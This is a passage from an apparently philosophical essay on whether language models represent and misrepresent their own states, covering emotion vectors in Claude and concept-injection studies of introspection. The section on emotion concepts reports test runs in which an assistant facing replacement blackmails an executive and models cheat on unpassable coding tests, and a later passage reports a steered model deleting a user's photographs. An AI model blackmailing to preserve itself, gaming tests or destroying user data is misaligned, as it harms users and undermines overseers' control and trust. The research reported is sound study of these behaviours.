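where Z is the property, h is the activations and H is uncertainty. If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences shows that the activations leave at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty, so they carry at least 0.8 bits of information.

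To test whether a model uses information about which words are nouns, a researcher alters its activations so that every plausible probe's predictions of which words are nouns become less certain, without changing anything else. If the model then gets worse at judging grammar, it was using the information. This is difficult in practice because the same activations may also carry other properties, such as whether a word is singular, and the change may disturb those too.

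The test for misrepresentation changes what the activations indicate instead of erasing it. Making them indicate the wrong part of speech should produce mistakes, and correcting them should remove mistakes. If the researcher's suspicion is right, changing the activations for "waltzes" to indicate a noun instead of a verb should make the model accept the sentence.

### Whose standard makes it an error

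Harding stipulates the task, so an activation is wrong only relative to the researcher's choice of task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) would avoid this difficulty by dropping the third criterion. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation needn't mention error. But without the possibility of error, it is hard to say how a representation differs from a relay such as the gun's firing pin.

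In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one speaker argues that an image classifier is mistaken when it labels a raccoon as a cat only because people wanted it to pick out cats. On this view, a language model that writes that the earth is flat may be predicting its text well. Its sentence is false because of how people read it, as a Wikipedia article can be, but the model isn't wrong "by its own lights".

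The speakers mainly give the function-based answer, with training in place of natural selection. A commenter prefers to locate the error in the system's predictions. If the system mistakes a cow for a horse at night, and so confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, it is wrong regardless of what anyone wanted from it.

For language models the two answers mostly agree, because training adjusts a model to predict well. A model that mistakes "waltzes" for a verb will tend to predict the wrong next words, and training penalised such predictions before any researcher studied them. So the objection doesn't show that all error in a language model depends on an observer. The objection is much stronger for "the earth is flat", which is the best prediction in some documents.

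### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied states that sound much more like feelings than parts of speech do. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word itself. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns that also occurred in neutral dialogues. This gave them one vector, or direction in the activations, per emotion.

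The vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. In one test, a user claimed to feel great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the rest of the message was identical.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model uses the vectors by steering it, which means adding a vector to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers scored its preferences on the Elo scale used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, enough to turn an even choice into one where the model picks that activity about 77% of the time. Steering with the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points.

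They also used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They ran it on an early version of the model, because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. The table shows how often the assistant resorted to blackmail.

| Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
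| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. In one example with milder steering, the model cheated but nothing it wrote sounded desperate.

The vectors do well on Harding's criteria. They carry information about emotions, and suppressing one changes the model's behaviour. Adding the "desperate" vector makes the model act as though the situation were desperate even though the text is unchanged, which is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation.

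These emotion vectors usually represent someone else's emotion. They came from stories about fictional characters, and they are also active when a user describes being evicted. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate patterns for the emotions of the speaker and the other party, but neither was specific to the assistant. The vectors also track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The team trained a probe to detect a lasting emotional state. It did well on their own dialogues, but in ordinary documents its responses were weak and occurred on passages with little emotional content.

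An actor's understanding that Hamlet is desperate affects how the actor speaks, but it isn't about the actor's own condition. Sofroniew and colleagues warn against dismissing the vectors on the grounds that they represent a character, because the model does everything it does for users by playing the assistant. That is a good reason to take the vectors seriously as causes of behaviour, but it doesn't make them representations of the network that plays the assistant.

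One of the paper's examples comes closer to representing the model's own state. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became more active as the assistant wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. A token budget is a resource the system can exhaust, like the robot's charge. Even here, the vector seems to represent how someone in that position would feel rather than the budget itself, which the text states as "501k tokens".

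### Injecting a concept

A model's statements about itself are weak evidence about its internal states, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this with concept injection, which involves putting a known state into the model and asking about it. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations when a user asked it to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a "bread" vector. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the model's activations while it answered.

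A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it had detected an injected concept before mentioning that concept, and named it correctly. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injection didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

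In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection affected the answer, but the model's report about its own state was false.

Lindsey sets four criteria for what the paper calls introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
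- Internality: the influence doesn't pass through the model's own output, as it would if the model noticed that it kept writing about bread.
- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers that it is in the state, and the report derives from this.

The last criterion separates representing a state from merely being affected by it. Suppose someone stimulates the part of a model that makes it write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because that word is now the most likely. The answer would be true, and the state would have caused it, but nothing in the model would have represented the state before it wrote the word.

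Lindsey's question is harder to answer in this way, because a tendency to write "bread" doesn't by itself lead to "yes, I detect something". Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude seems to have been mistaken about an earlier state. When Lindsey forced an out-of-place "bread" into Claude's reply and asked about it, Claude normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Claude called it intentional. Claude apparently used those earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word, and the injection led it to the wrong answer.

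### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, soon repeated the main experiment on two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported detecting an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama in 31.7%, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever concept had been injected.

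Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then make up its content, much as people often invent reasons for their own behaviour. They think models that name the concept do so because the injection pushes them towards that word. Their controls also show that injection easily distorts answers. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it gave either of these answers, so some of the effect seems to be real.

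*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) describes part of how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. By default, a set of "gate" features pushes the model to answer no. An injection activates many other features, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

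The circuit appears to come from the later stage of training, when a model is trained to favor some answers over others. Before that stage, Gemma reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one was present. Removing the pattern that makes the trained model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. So a model's denial that it detects a change is poor evidence that the change went undetected internally.

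Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between what a model detects and what it answers. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking whether the model had detected it. The probability of a yes was 0.3%, although the model's later layers showed clear signs of detection that faded just before the output. When the prompt explained how such introspection could work, the probability rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% when no concept had been injected.

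### What the reports are about

Even if a model reliably answers yes when someone has altered its activations, its report might be about something other than the alteration. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations have been altered" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, just as salty blood and a need for water usually occur together in a dehydrated animal.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models detect injections specifically or respond to oddness in general. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no injection into its activations. Four open models often classed these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. This is good evidence that the models were responding to oddness in general. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models because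 the experiment requires access to a model's activations.

The results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their Qwen model did about as well when the prompt falsely stated that someone had retrained its weights, so it seems unable to identify what kind of change occurred.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task that models can't solve just by sensing that something is odd. They kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten marked positions, and asked the model which position it was. Three models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. The models rarely identified the position when the researchers put the concept word in the text instead. One group of components influenced whether a model reported a change, and another helped determine which position it named. The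 Llama model also named a position on over a third of the trials where nothing had been injected, so the reports were not always reliable.

Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model monitors its own states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. The report would be accurate and grounded in the state it described, but it wouldn't involve what they call second-order computation, in which one representation is about another. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change already counts as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words.

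Both sides are partly right, because they are asking about different contents. On a function-based theory, the simple rule's signal could represent that the activations are abnormal, and it would be false if it went off in a normal run. Such a signal would already represent the system's own condition, but it wouldn't represent the abnormal state as a thought about bread. Naming the right concept is better evidence of that more specific representation, and most models do badly at it.

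Gemma 3 27B, the best open model in recent tests, does somewhat better. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into models that process both images and text, and asked them to distinguish what they had seen from what they had thought. When shown a plain grey image, Gemma detected the injection in 45% of trials with 100 new concepts. In 33% of trials, it also named the concept and attributed it to its thoughts rather than the image. Of the models that could be compared, only Gemma named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than injection alone would explain.

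### Reports that bypass the state

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model to describe its activations can fail to make its reports depend on them. The team trained small models to state how active one of the model's own artificial neurons was at a particular word. After ordinary training, the models did this well on new text. But when the team changed the neuron's value, the reports often didn't reflect the change, especially for neurons in later layers.

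Presumably the models had learned which words usually excite the neuron and estimated its value from the text, much as a physiologist could estimate a pilot's blood oxygen from the altimeter without examining the pilot. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. They reduced it by altering the neuron's value during training and rewarding reports of the altered value. The resulting models tracked such changes much better and also reported natural values more accurately on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill didn't extend to neurons left out of training. Tang and colleagues claim only that the reports depend on the right state, not that the models represent that state as their own.

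A recent experiment on pain shows how much a state's effects can differ from reports of it. Earlier researchers had identified a "pain" direction in several open models and reported that it responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. If so, it would be a better candidate than Claude's emotion vectors for a state about the model itself. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) confirmed this pattern of responses in some early and middle layers but found the opposite in late ones.

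Ferrara added the direction while models worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the direction active during the question made little difference to the reports. Yet just before the answer, a probe could distinguish injected pain from injected sadness almost perfectly. The direction also affected the model's choices. When given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials under "pain" and at most 29% under "sadness".

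The label "pain" may be too strong, since the models' free writing under this direction filled up with words such as "guilty" and "worthless" and never mentioned physical pain. The state still carries information and guides behaviour, yet the models didn't report it. Smaller models learned to report it without error after a little training, in which the text was the same in every condition, so they couldn't infer the answer from it. They did badly when Ferrara tested them on states outside that training.

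Ferrara's earlier framework, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), had likewise found that reports from eight open models were no better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the detection rates in Gemma and the larger Qwen, though differences in models, prompts and injection strength may all contribute to the discrepancy. All these experiments used models much less capable than the strongest of late 2026. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models that Lindsey tested, did best, but among the others, more capable models did not reliably do better, so nobody can safely extrapolate to the newest models.

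### How far activations resemble bodily states

A model's activations are part of its own condition, as blood oxygen is part of a pilot's, and they can change what the model does without the model reporting them. When Lindsey injected concepts very strongly, Claude lost track of the question and rambled about the injected concept, or produced garbled text. The injection had impaired the process needed to report it, as hypoxia can in a pilot.

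The comparison is weaker in other respects. The model uses its activations to represent things, whereas the pilot doesn't use blood to think. Injecting "bread" is therefore more like stimulating someone's brain with an electrode than depriving them of food, and correctly reporting the injection is more like noticing a stray thought than feeling hungry. The model also has nothing at stake, because it doesn't have to keep its activations near a set point to keep running.

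In place of a body, a language model has the hardware that runs it and the resources it uses up. Claude could write that it had used 501,000 tokens presumably because the count appeared in its text, much as a pilot can report his blood oxygen level by reading an oximeter. Engineers could instead feed the remaining budget straight into the activations, and train the model on altered values, as Tang and colleagues did, so that it couldn't estimate the budget from the length of the conversation. If a falsely low value then made the model hurry through a task it had ample tokens to finish, it would be wrong about its own condition, much like a mouse that drinks when its body has enough water.
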